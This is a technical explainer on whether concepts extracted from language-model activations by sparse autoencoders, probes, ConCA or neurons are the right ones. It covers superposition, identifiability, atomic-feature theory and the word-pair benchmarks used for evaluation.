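# How to test whether concepts extracted from language models are the right ones

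## Activations, concepts and the methods that extract them

Concept extraction is part of interpretability, the field that studies what trained neural networks compute and how. Its methods break the numbers inside a language model into parts, in the hope that each part stands for something a person would recognise, such as past tense, negative sentiment or the mention of an animal. Researchers have built many of these decompositions. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) released more than 200 of them, together with a suite of tests. As *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) notes, nobody knows the true features of a language model. This makes the decompositions hard to test, because their parts can't be checked against a known correct set.

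Here, a concept is a human-understandable property of a text that can take different values. Tense is a concept whose values include past and present. Sentiment, topic and grammatical number are also concepts.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at every position in a text it produces a probability for each possible next token. It computes these probabilities through a stack of layers, which Levine (2026) outlines in *Math for AI safety*. Some layers multiply a list of numbers by a matrix of learned weights, add constants and apply a simple nonlinear function to each entry. These alternate with attention layers, which carry information from one position to another. An activation is the list of numbers that the model holds at one layer for one token. It has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a very small open model, and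 4,096 in Llama-3-8B.

Given Levine's fragment "The keys on the table", a competent model should rank "are" above "is" as the next word, even though the nearest noun is singular. For this to happen, the activation at "table" must carry some trace of the plural subject by the time the model makes its prediction. The question is what form that trace takes.

In language models, a single entry in the list of activations rarely seems to correspond to a single concept. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) cite a neuron (one such entry) in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Reading that neuron alone would not show which of these was present.

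### Concepts as directions

An activation with 512 entries is a point in a space of 512 dimensions. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions in this space, so that an activation x is a weighted sum:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Each a is the direction of one concept, and the z in front of it is how strongly that concept is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularized this picture, but the best-known example is older. In some collections of word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

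The linear representation hypothesis holds better in some cases than in others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on one test and fewer than 30% on a larger one. It also separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept is a direction, from a weak version, that some concepts are. The strong version fails because several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute because its defenders can always say that it doesn't cover a given counterexample. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to name the model, layer, concept and texts behind every claim. That seems right, and it limits what any benchmark score can mean, since success with tense at a middle layer of one model is no evidence about sentiment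 at the last layer of another.

Directions also allow a model to store more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. For example, a model with two dimensions can represent five concepts as arrows of length 1 from a common origin to the corners of a regular pentagon, numbered around the circle. Neighbouring arrows are 72° apart. If concepts 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the activation is the sum of their arrows. Projecting that sum onto arrow 1 gives a reading for concept 1 of 1 + cos 72°, or 1.31. The correct reading is 1, and the surplus is interference from concept 2. The readings for the three absent concepts are negative (−0.5, −1.62 and −0.5), so a rule can remove them by setting negative numbers to zero.

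Now suppose that concepts 1 and 3 are present instead. Their arrows are 144° apart and add up to an arrow of length 0.62 that points exactly along arrow 2. Concept 2 alone, at strength 0.62, would give the same activation, so the activation alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

Collisions of this kind matter less when few concepts are present at once. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, arranged in the pentagon. Spaces with thousands of dimensions can hold far more concepts. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that if at most k of m concepts are active in any text,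 a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to store them all and read each one off with a weighted sum. For fixed k, the number of concepts can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

None of this establishes that superposition is why real neurons respond to unrelated things. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that such neurons also appear in models with spare capacity, and that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

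### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of many overlapping directions, one can try to work backwards from a large pile of activations to the directions. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network with two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list f:

f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

Here E is a matrix, b and c are lists of constants, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The decoder, with its own matrix D, rebuilds the activation from f:

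x̂ = Df + c

Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The left-hand term measures the error in the rebuilt activation. The other term penalizes all activity in f, with a weight λ that the researcher sets, and so pushes most entries to zero. The columns of D usually have a fixed length, because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking f and stretching D. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries.

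In the SAEs in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), the list f is 32 times as long as the activation x, and typically a few dozen of its entries are above zero. Without the pressure towards sparsity, an SAE with such a long list could copy each entry of x into its own slot and leave the rest at zero, which would be useless.

An extracted feature is one entry of f, with a value for every token. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) treats it as a pair of weight sets, one in the encoder that determines when the feature switches on and one in the decoder that determines what it adds to the activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) gives a clear example, a feature that was active almost only on apostrophes. Removing it from the activation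 worsened the model's prediction of the letter "s", as in "let's", more than any other prediction. The feature did not fire on all apostrophes, and two other features covered those in contexts such as "we'll" and "don't".

An SAE can reach a low loss with the wrong concepts, because no term in the loss refers to concepts. In the pentagon, even an SAE that had learned all five correct directions would get a lower loss by representing the sum of arrows 1 and 3 as concept 2, since one entry of 0.62 is penalized less than two entries of 1. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) saw this on a large scale in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial activations whose true directions they had chosen. In their more realistic setting, three of four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions.

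SAEs that differ only in their random starting point learn partly different features, which has made many researchers doubt that there is anything definite to find. But Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs of many sizes on two large text-embedding models and found that about 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 entries had counterparts in every larger one, up to 131,072 entries. A good share of what SAEs find is therefore stable, but stability does not show what a feature stands for. A feature that confuses two concepts could recur just as consistently if the two often appear together in the training texts.

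### Probes, and the appeal of methods without labels

The older way to look for a concept is to choose it in advance and train a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier, on activations from texts labeled for that concept. Brinkmann and colleagues used sentences in 23 languages, already labeled for tense, number, gender and similar concepts under linguists' annotation schemes. They ran the sentences through Llama-3-8B and trained one probe per concept and language on the activations at a middle layer.

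A probe's direction may differ from the direction along which the model stores the concept. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with "cat" and "happy". Suppose a model adds (1, 0) to the activation for "cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for "happy". When both are present, a projection onto the "cat" direction gives 1.6. A probe with weights (1, −0.75) gives exactly 1, because it cancels the contribution from "happy". In this case the probe measures "cat" more accurately than the projection does, even though its direction is not the one the model uses to store "cat". SAEs have the same ambiguity, because their encoder and decoder may point in different directions for a single feature.

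Probes have a great advantage for testing because the label specifies what the probe should detect. But labelling takes effort, and a probe can find only what someone thought to look for. An SAE needs only activations, which Brinkmann and colleagues took from 250 million tokens of ordinary, unlabelled text. It returns thousands of candidates, some of which may correspond to properties that no one had listed. *Position* (2025) bases its case for SAEs on this ability to discover unknowns. The drawback is that an SAE does not name the candidates it returns.

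### One feature, three readings

Suppose a researcher sorts texts by how strongly they activate an extracted feature, and the top results are sentences from news reports with past-tense verbs, such as "The council rejected the plan" and "Police arrested two men". The feature could represent the past tense, which is the natural label, but it could also represent the reporting of events or the style of news writing. More examples from the same newspapers would not show which of the three is right.

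Texts that pull the three properties apart would. The table gives four, with the value that each reading predicts at the verb.

| Text | If it stands for past tense | If it stands for reported events | If it stands for news style |
|---|---|---|---|
| A letter: "Grandma always hated that sofa." | active | silent | silent |
| A chat message: "So the bus hits the gate and the driver just walks off." | silent | active | silent |
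| Background in a news article: "The ministry employs 4,000 people." | silent | silent | active |
| A headline: "Minister resigns after budget vote" | silent | active | active |

A feature might also respond only when two or all three properties occur together, so a full test needs all eight combinations, each with many different verbs. It must also rule out the simpler explanation that the feature responds to a few specific words, such as "said".

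A feature may respond to particular tokens rather than to the concept it appears to represent. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, which earlier work had taken as a sign that they represented reasoning. They inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the candidate features. For the remaining features, they had a language model write texts without reasoning that activated the feature and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. No feature passed every test. Their criteria were strict, and reasoning is a much vaguer property than tense, so the result does not carry over directly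 to grammar. Brinkmann and colleagues found features in Llama-3-8B that were active on past-tense forms in several languages, so English spelling cannot be the whole explanation for those features.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) write in *Concept Component Analysis* that it remains unclear what criteria we should use to decide whether a feature captures a concept. This is partly because people who test features have been asking different questions.

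### What a test can ask

The table is about whether the extracted feature tracks a property of the text. To test this, the tester takes texts for which the property's value is known, measures the feature's value on each, and checks whether the two values rise and fall together. The answer does not depend on how the model works inside.

A feature that tracks a property may still not match how the model represents it, because much can be extracted from activations with enough effort. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, a model's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. Recovering tense from activations is therefore unsurprising, and is little evidence of the form in which the model stores it. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which researchers trained probes on a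 model of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a piece was white or black reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. Both descriptions of the board are true, but only the second is close to the model's own format. Similarly, a feature that fires on every "Monday" and nothing else would track Mondays perfectly but miss the circle of weekdays.

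To find out whether the model uses the feature, the tester has to change the activation while the model runs and see whether the output changes as expected from the concept. Observation alone can't show this. Liu and Deng ran this kind of test on features whose weights pointed to a particular group of output words. They set each feature to zero, measured the effect on its top word, and compared this with the effect of removing a comparable feature that pointed to no such group. Removing the feature that pointed to a group had the larger effect in 88–100% of the pairs, depending on model and layer.

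What a test shows depends on which output the tester measures. When Brinkmann and colleagues removed the features that several languages shared, the accuracy of their probes fell to 61% on average. Because the probes are not part of the model, this drop is evidence only about where the information is located. Another experiment, in which they altered features for tense, number and gender and examined the model's translations, gave evidence about whether the model uses the information.

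An effect on the output also doesn't prove that the feature's label is right. Ma and colleagues give the example of a feature that only detects the word "wait". Strengthening it can make a model write "wait" more often and change the style of everything that follows, even though the feature doesn't represent reflection.

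## What would count as a correct recovery

To score a feature that is supposed to represent the plural, a tester has to decide what value it should take on each text. It should be on for "The dogs", but in "In those days the sheep" the sheep could be one animal or many, so the feature could reasonably be on, off or somewhere in between. Choosing among these requires a theory of what a language model's activations contain, because the labels "singular" and "plural" don't determine which value is correct.

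Liu and colleagues offer such a theory. Their Concept Component Analysis (ConCA) consists of a theorem about activations and an extraction method based on it.

### Concepts that generate text

The theorem starts from an idealized account of where text comes from. Hidden concepts z₁, z₂, …, each with a limited number of values, generate both the context x and the next token y:

p(x, y) = Σ p(x | z) p(y | z) p(z)

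The sum runs over all combinations z of concept values, and the concepts may depend on one another in any way. But once their values are fixed, the context holds no further information about the next token. This is a strong assumption because it requires the concepts to cover everything in the context that helps predict the next token. For example, the next word after "Monday, Tuesday," is probably "Wednesday", so the last weekday mentioned has to be one of the concepts. The full list must include many concepts that nobody would think to list with tense and sentiment.

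The language model, for its part, gives each possible next token y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Here f(x) is the activation at the last layer, and g(y) is a list of weights that the model keeps for token y. The theorem states that, under three conditions,

f(x) ≈ A[log p(zᵢ | x)] + b

The bracket is a single column that lists, for every value of every concept, the logarithm of that value's probability given the context. A is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed list of constants, so an activation is roughly a weighted sum of log-probabilities.

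Suppose, for example, that tense and number are the only concepts, and that the next token must be "is", "are", "was" or "were". Suppose also that after "In those days the sheep", the past tense is 90% probable and the plural is 80% probable, independently of each other. Multiplying the probabilities gives 72% for "were", 18% for "was", 8% for "are" and 2% for "is".

A model can produce these probabilities from an activation with two entries, the log-odds of the past and the log-odds of the plural:

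f(x) = (log p(past) − log p(present), log p(plural) − log p(singular)) = (log 9, log 4) ≈ (2.20, 1.39)

Let the token weights be (0, 0) for "is", (1, 0) for "was", (0, 1) for "are" and (1, 1) for "were". The exponentials are 1, 9, 4 and 36, and dividing each by their sum, 50, gives the four percentages. The theorem's formula holds exactly here, with b = 0. If the column lists past, present, plural and singular in that order, the rows of A are (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1).

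An earlier theorem by some of the same researchers used one log-probability for every combination of concept values. For ten concepts with two values each, that means 1,024 entries instead of 20. Single concepts are also hard to read off, because the probability of past tense is the sum of the probabilities of past singular and past plural, and no weighted sum of two logarithms gives the logarithm of a sum.

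### The three conditions

The diversity condition is the least troublesome. For an activation with m entries, it requires at least m + 1 tokens whose weights differ in independent directions. In the example, "is", "was" and "are" satisfy it. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, and Liu and colleagues found that the output weights of three Pythia models covered nearly every direction.

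A stronger requirement is that the context must almost completely determine the values of all concepts. The formula treats the concepts separately, which works in the example only because tense and number are independent given the context. Suppose the context instead leaves two possibilities, past singular at 99% and present plural at 1%. The true log-probability of "are" is then log 0.01, or −4.6. Adding the separate log-probabilities of "present" and "plural" gives −9.2, twice the true value, even though the context leaves hardly any doubt. Liu and colleagues prove that the average error, weighted by the probability of each combination, goes to zero as the context becomes decisive. But the error for the improbable combination grows as this happens, and the column contains both probable and improbable values.

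Liu and colleagues tested how nearly real activations determine concepts. They trained probes to separate pairs of words such as "accept" and "accepted", and measured the remaining uncertainty in bits, where 0 is certainty and 1 is a coin toss. The uncertainty was typically 0.1–0.3 bits in the smallest Pythia model and mostly below 0.15 in two larger ones. This is an easy version of the test, since the form of the word shows the concept. The probes also took one concept at a time, whereas the theorem requires low uncertainty about all of them together, and a hundred independent concepts with 0.1 bits each would add up to 10 bits. In running text, uncertainty is normal. After "The keys on the table", the coming verb should be plural, but it could be in any tense.

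The strangest of the three conditions, regularity, requires that the probabilities of the concepts hardly depend on which token comes next. In the example they depend on it completely, because "was" implies the past and "is" the present, yet the formula is exact. Taken literally, the condition undermines the theorem. If tokens carry almost no information about concepts, then concepts barely help predict tokens, and the model would make the same prediction after every context. The proof has the same problem. Liu and colleagues use a lemma to drop an unwanted term from their equation, but the lemma also sends the term containing the concepts to zero, which leaves only f(x) ≈ b. In the example, the unwanted term vanishes because each verb determines both concepts, which is the opposite of what the condition requires.

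The formula can be true, but the proof does not establish when, so the formula is better treated as a hypothesis about activations. Liu and colleagues found some evidence for it using an artificial language with five two-valued concepts, where probes on a model with ten-entry activations identified the concepts with 92% accuracy. This supports the claim that a weighted sum is enough to read off each concept. It is weaker evidence that the weighted sum is a log-probability, because a model that stored concepts in some other linear form could do just as well.

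### A graded target

If the formula is right, a feature for the plural should equal log p(plural | x). This is 0 when the plural is certain, −0.22 at 80% probability, −0.69 at 50% and −4.6 at 1%. Zero therefore means the concept is fully present, whereas in an SAE it means the feature is absent.

ConCA's training objective takes account of this reversal. The network has the same two halves as an SAE:

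ẑ = N(E f(x) + c)

f̂(x) = Dẑ + d

loss = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖² + α(h(ẑ₁) + h(ẑ₂) + … + h(ẑₙ))

N is a step such as normalization, which puts the entries on a common scale and is meant to limit overfitting. It replaces the ReLU in an SAE. The penalty, with weight α, applies to h(ẑ) instead of ẑ and is meant to make only a few concept values probable in any one context. Ideally, h would be the exponential function, which turns log-probabilities back into probabilities. Because exponentials of large numbers make training unstable, Liu and colleagues use smoother substitutes, such as log(1 + eᶻ).

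This loss does not force the entries of ẑ to be log-probabilities. They can rise above zero, and the implied probabilities of "past" and "present" need not add up to 1. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues limited the range of the activations so that they could use the true exponential. The correlation with the probes' estimates was about 0.70, compared with 0.73 for the substitute on unlimited activations. The comparison is loose and the gap is small, but the result does not support the idea that ConCA's scores come from following the theory closely.

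The graded target also requires different test texts. A feature could equal the log-probability of the plural, equal the probability itself, or act as a switch that flips at 50%. All three would sort texts into singular and plural in the same way, so on/off labels cannot distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires ambiguous texts, such as "In those days the sheep", and a defensible estimate of how probable the plural is. ConCA's evaluation gets its estimates from probes trained on word pairs.

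Even the two values of one concept have different targets. As the probability of the plural rises from 99% to 99.9%, its logarithm barely changes, from −0.010 to −0.001, while the logarithm for the singular falls from −4.6 to −6.9. A benchmark has to specify whether the target is the logarithm for the plural, the logarithm for the singular, or the difference between them. The theorem is also awkward to use for this purpose, because it requires contexts that leave little doubt, and such contexts don't produce intermediate probabilities.

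### Why data alone cannot single out the concepts

Identifiability is the question of whether the data could in principle determine the concepts, and which changes to the concepts would leave the data the same. In the sheep example, we can replace the model's two entries with their sum and difference, (3.58, 0.81), and change the token weights to (0.5, 0.5) for "was", (0.5, −0.5) for "are" and (1, 0) for "were". Every prediction stays the same, in this context and in all others, but neither entry now stands for tense or number.

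Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved a general result of this kind in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. There are infinitely many ways to transform any set of two or more independent, continuous hidden factors so that every new factor depends on every old one, while the distribution of the factors, and so of the data, stays the same. The data alone therefore give no basis for choosing the original factors over the transformed ones. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on image data and found that the random starting point and the training settings often mattered more than the choice of method.

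The same thing can happen with two-valued concepts. Suppose that past and present are equally common, singular and plural are equally common, and tense and number are independent. Define an odd concept that is on for past singular and present plural, and off otherwise. This concept is also on half the time and is independent of tense. Tense and the odd concept together describe the data just as completely as tense and number do.

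Further assumptions can narrow the choice. Requiring each concept to contribute its own direction to the activation rules out the odd concept in the sheep example, but it still allows the sum and difference. Assuming sparsity can rule those out too. If many texts involve one concept without the other, their activations lie along that concept's direction, and a method designed to use few features per text will select that direction over a mixture.

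Liu and colleagues rely on sparsity in this way, but acknowledge that they don't know whether the matrix A in a real language model meets the mathematical requirements for a unique solution. The problem is worse when there are more concepts than dimensions. In the smallest Pythia model, ConCA learns 32,768 features from activations with 512 entries. Liu and colleagues note that several sparse solutions may then fit equally well, and some may capture noise. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, regard identifiability problems as central to the field's false discoveries. They point out that SAEs, probes and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. They recommend treating each explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives.

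A fair score should ignore differences that have no bearing on which concept a feature represents.

| Change to the extracted features | Example | Should the score ignore it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | The plural is feature 4,012 instead of feature 7 | Yes, because the order is arbitrary |
| Rescaling | The feature's values double and its direction halves | Yes, because the product is the same |
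| Adding a constant | Every value of the feature is higher by 3 | Yes, because the constants in the decoder absorb it |
| Reversing the sign | The feature is high for the singular and low for the plural | Yes, if the target is a two-valued concept and not one of its values |
| Bending | The feature equals the probability and not its logarithm | Only if the theory behind the test doesn't specify the shape |
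| Mixing | Two features equal the sum and difference of tense and number | No |

A benchmark is most useful for the case in the last row. The data may not rule out a mixture of concepts, but a mixture is still the wrong answer for someone who wants to know about tense. A test of concept recovery therefore largely tests whether a method's built-in assumptions, such as sparsity, happen to suit the concepts in question.

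### Whether there is one true set of features

An answer key also assumes that there is something definite to recover, and the instability of SAEs casts doubt on that. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. Only about 30% of the features were shared. They concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be taken as a complete list of the features the model uses.

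Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view using different methods in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of features "canonical" if it is unique, complete and made up of features that don't break down further. When they moved features from a large SAE into a smaller one, some improved its reconstructions, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. They then trained another SAE on the directions a large SAE had learned, and many of these broke down into simpler parts. For example, a feature for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

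If they are right, a benchmark cannot have one definitive list of answers for a model. It could still have a list for a specific purpose, such as finding the grammatical concepts that interest a linguist, but it would have to specify how fine-grained the concepts should be. A method that returned "Einstein" and one that returned the three components of that concept could both be correct, so the benchmark would need to accept either answer or give a reason for accepting only one.

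#### Atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that a single true set of features can exist even if SAEs are unstable. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K "atomic" features from a total of M, with directions distinct enough for the features to be recovered from the activation. If every combination of K features occurs, with enough variety in their strengths, then the set is unique in a strong sense. No other exact description uses fewer features per text, and any description with fewer features in total needs at least 2K features for some texts.

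They illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. A single word for that scene would be convenient, but the speaker would then need another word meaning "without the sidewalk" to describe a tree on its own. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" cover more situations without requiring more words.

Real SAEs are too small to hold every atomic feature. Peng and colleagues prove that a well-trained SAE with the correct sparsity setting still recovers the features that are common enough relative to the combined frequency of those that don't fit. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls off as 1/i², the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the SAE's size, though SAEs recovered far more in simulations. The proof also requires features to occur apart from each other, since no method could separate two that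 always appear together.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory's three predictions on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. They trained the SAEs on 90 million texts, using two embedding models, each of which turns a whole text into a single list of numbers.

One prediction is that features of small SAEs persist in larger ones. Many appear to, since about 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature SAEs persisted. Judging persistence by whether features rose and fell together across texts gave 60% for one model and 66% for the other.

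The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different texts will share features. Between 26% and 59% of SAE directions matched across pairs of datasets. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the figure was at most 15% and typically about 1%, so similarity between the datasets can't fully explain the SAE matches.

Earlier researchers had seen broad features in small SAEs split into narrower ones in larger SAEs, which suggested that the "right" features depend on the chosen size. Peng and colleagues' most surprising prediction was that the broad features would return at still larger sizes. With 512 features, one SAE had a feature for the initial letter "a" that caught 88–100% of examples in each of four subgroups, starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 features, the closest match caught every "ah" example but only 24–39%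 of the other subgroups, which had their own features. With 131,072 features, a single feature again caught 93–100% of each subgroup, and the four letter pairs also had separate features. The dip at the middle size disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use more features per text, so an overly strict sparsity setting may have caused it.

These results weaken the argument from instability. The figures of 30% and 70% don't directly conflict, because 30% of 131,000 features is about 39,000, while 70% of 4,096 is fewer than 3,000. A large, stable core with an unstable tail of rare features would be consistent with both. But Peng and colleagues worked with embeddings of whole texts, and they propose testing activations inside language models next. The theory is also about the most economical sparse description, so it doesn't guarantee that atomic features are human concepts. Whether people would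 recognize them is a separate, empirical question.

An answer key based on this theory would rank concepts by how often they appear in the training texts, and it would be unfair to penalize a small SAE for missing the rare ones. Mixed features would also need careful scoring. One feature in a 4,096-feature SAE responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while the largest SAE had a separate feature for each. The mixed feature matches none of the three concepts well, but under the theory, this results from limited space.

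The theory also gives a reason to compare features by the texts on which they are active rather than by their directions. When one concept always implies another, as "spaniel" implies "dog", the "spaniel" direction can include more or less of the "dog" direction without losing accuracy, as long as the value of the "dog" feature changes to compensate. Both features are still active on exactly the same texts. A score that compared directions would therefore penalize a method for an arbitrary choice.

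ConCA and the atomic theory both treat activations as sums of directions with fixed meanings, but Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives a reason to be careful about this. He trained a single vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths when added to its activations. He also found pairs of vectors that steered towards two different tasks separately but towards an unrelated third task when added together. Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so the experiments don't show that ordinary text produces anything similar. But a direction alone doesn't determine an effect, so an answer key made of directions should state the range of strengths over which each one is supposed to keep its meaning.

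#### Neurons as the units

A third view is that the model already has the right units, namely the neurons in its feed-forward layers. Each neuron computes one number and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the activation. (The entries of the activation are often called neurons too, but they are different.) In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. He counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron separately, and estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of these sides have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. He also says that the numbers depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as "one thing".

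His colleagues at the company Goodfire followed with a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialized sub-networks of another Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one far more important than the rest, although some had several unrelated roles.

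Considering what a neuron adds to the output, as well as which inputs activate it, can change how we judge it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that promotes the word "John" both after a prompt about who wrote one of the Gospels and after one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron has the same effect on the output even though the inputs have little in common. In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

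Even a neuron with a clear role is only a small part of what a model does with a token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. A full account of a single prediction could therefore have hundreds of thousands of entries, even if most neurons have one job, a claim the post did not test.

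Neurons have an advantage for a benchmark because the list of units is fixed once the model is trained, so it doesn't depend on the random seed of an extraction method. The description of each neuron still needs checking, which again requires deciding what counts as one concept, such as whether promoting "John" is one concept or two. If the answer key paired each concept with a single neuron, a good account of the model could also fail the test, because many neurons may contribute to tense, each in its own set of contexts.

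The right units may also depend on the part of the model being studied. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to pack extra features into the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, but not into the feed-forward neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If so, the answer key could be a list of neurons for the feed-forward layers but would still have to be a list of directions for the residual stream. ConCA's evaluation uses the last layer's activations, which belong to the residual stream, so even a complete list of neurons would not supply its answer key.

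## Pairs of texts that differ in one concept

ConCA's answer key comes from pairs of words such as "accept" and "accepted". If two texts differ only in tense, any difference between their activations must come from tense, so the tester doesn't need to list everything else the texts express. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the term "counterfactual pairs" for items that differ in only one hidden concept. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) defines a concept as any factor that one can vary in isolation.

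This should work because, in ConCA's formula, subtracting one text's activation from the other's removes the constant and every concept that is equally probable in both texts, leaving only the contribution of the concept that changed. If the two entries are the log-odds from the sheep example, a text at (−3, 1.4) and its partner at (3, 1.4) differ by (6, 0), a difference only in tense.

Pairs also keep a probe from learning accidental correlations. Park and colleagues give the example of French texts that are disproportionately about men. A probe that learns to detect French from such texts may also respond to signs of maleness. Pairs such as "king" and "roi", or "queen" and "reine", prevent this because both words in a pair have the same gender.

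### From an analogy test to 27 concepts

Liu and colleagues took their pairs from Park and colleagues, who derived most of them from the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) originally introduced BATS to test word vectors, which give each word one list of numbers regardless of context. The test uses questions such as "Athens is to Greece as Paris is to what?", which a program answers with the same arithmetic that leads from "king" to "queen". BATS has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, which yield 99,200 questions. Ten relations are about inflection, ten about building new words from old ones, ten about word meaning and ten about general knowledge.

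With GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, only 28.5% of the answers were correct, and results varied widely between relations. With another set of vectors, Gladkova and colleagues reached 71% for regular plurals and 79% for capitals, but never more than 2% for pairs like "provide" and "provider". All three relations are among ConCA's 27. A modern language model may handle "-er" words far better than these vectors did, but the low score suggests that a relation with a clear name need not correspond to a single direction.

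The 27 relations fall into four groups. By addition, they contain 2,024 word pairs.

| Group | Relations | Word pairs | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb forms and words built from verbs | 10 | 500 | accept/accepted, agree/agreement |
| Adjectives | 5 | 360 | able/unable, bad/worse |
| Nouns and others | 8 | 512 | album/albums, actor/actress, always/Always |
| Translations | 4 | 652 | April/avril, ami/Freund |

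BATS has no relations for translation, letter case or pronouns, so at least six of the 27 must come from another source. The relations also differ greatly in size. The pronoun-to-possessive relation ("he" and "his") has 4 pairs and the German-to-Spanish relation has 228, but both count equally in ConCA's final score, which averages over relations.

The 27 concepts amount to 18. Six of the relations connect the same four verb forms, as in "add", "adds", "adding" and "added", which are values of one concept. The four translation relations connect English, French, German and Spanish, which are values of another. Comparative and superlative are also two values of one concept. The overlapping relations aren't independent tests either, because if each one is a direction, the French-to-German and German-to-Spanish directions must add up to the French-to-Spanish direction.

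Every text in the set is a single word, so the set doesn't cover how one sentence follows from another, what position a writer takes or what a speaker intends. Liu and colleagues acknowledged part of this gap and added 23 relations for properties such as sentiment, toxicity, stance and politeness. ConCA again scored higher than the SAEs. But the new pairs are still words or short phrases, and some are odd. The true-to-false relation includes the pair "earth" and "flat-earth", but only statements can be true or false. The rude-to-polite relation pairs "shut up" with "please speak", which asks for the opposite action.

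### What else changes within a pair

Not all the pairs in the original 27 relations differ in a single concept, although Liu and colleagues describe them that way. "Always" and "always" differ only in the capital letter, and "album" and "albums" differ almost only in number, but several of the examples they chose to illustrate the relations don't fit that description.

| Pair | Relation | What else changes |
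|---|---|---|
| bad / terrible | frequent to infrequent | The intensity |
| begin / beginner | verb to verb + "-er" | The part of speech, and an action becomes a person who is new to something |
| according / accordingly | adjective to adverb | The meaning, since "accordingly" usually means "therefore" |
| bus / seats | thing to part | Singular becomes plural |
| ami / Freund | French to German | A small initial letter becomes a capital |
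| ant / black | thing to colour | Nearly everything |

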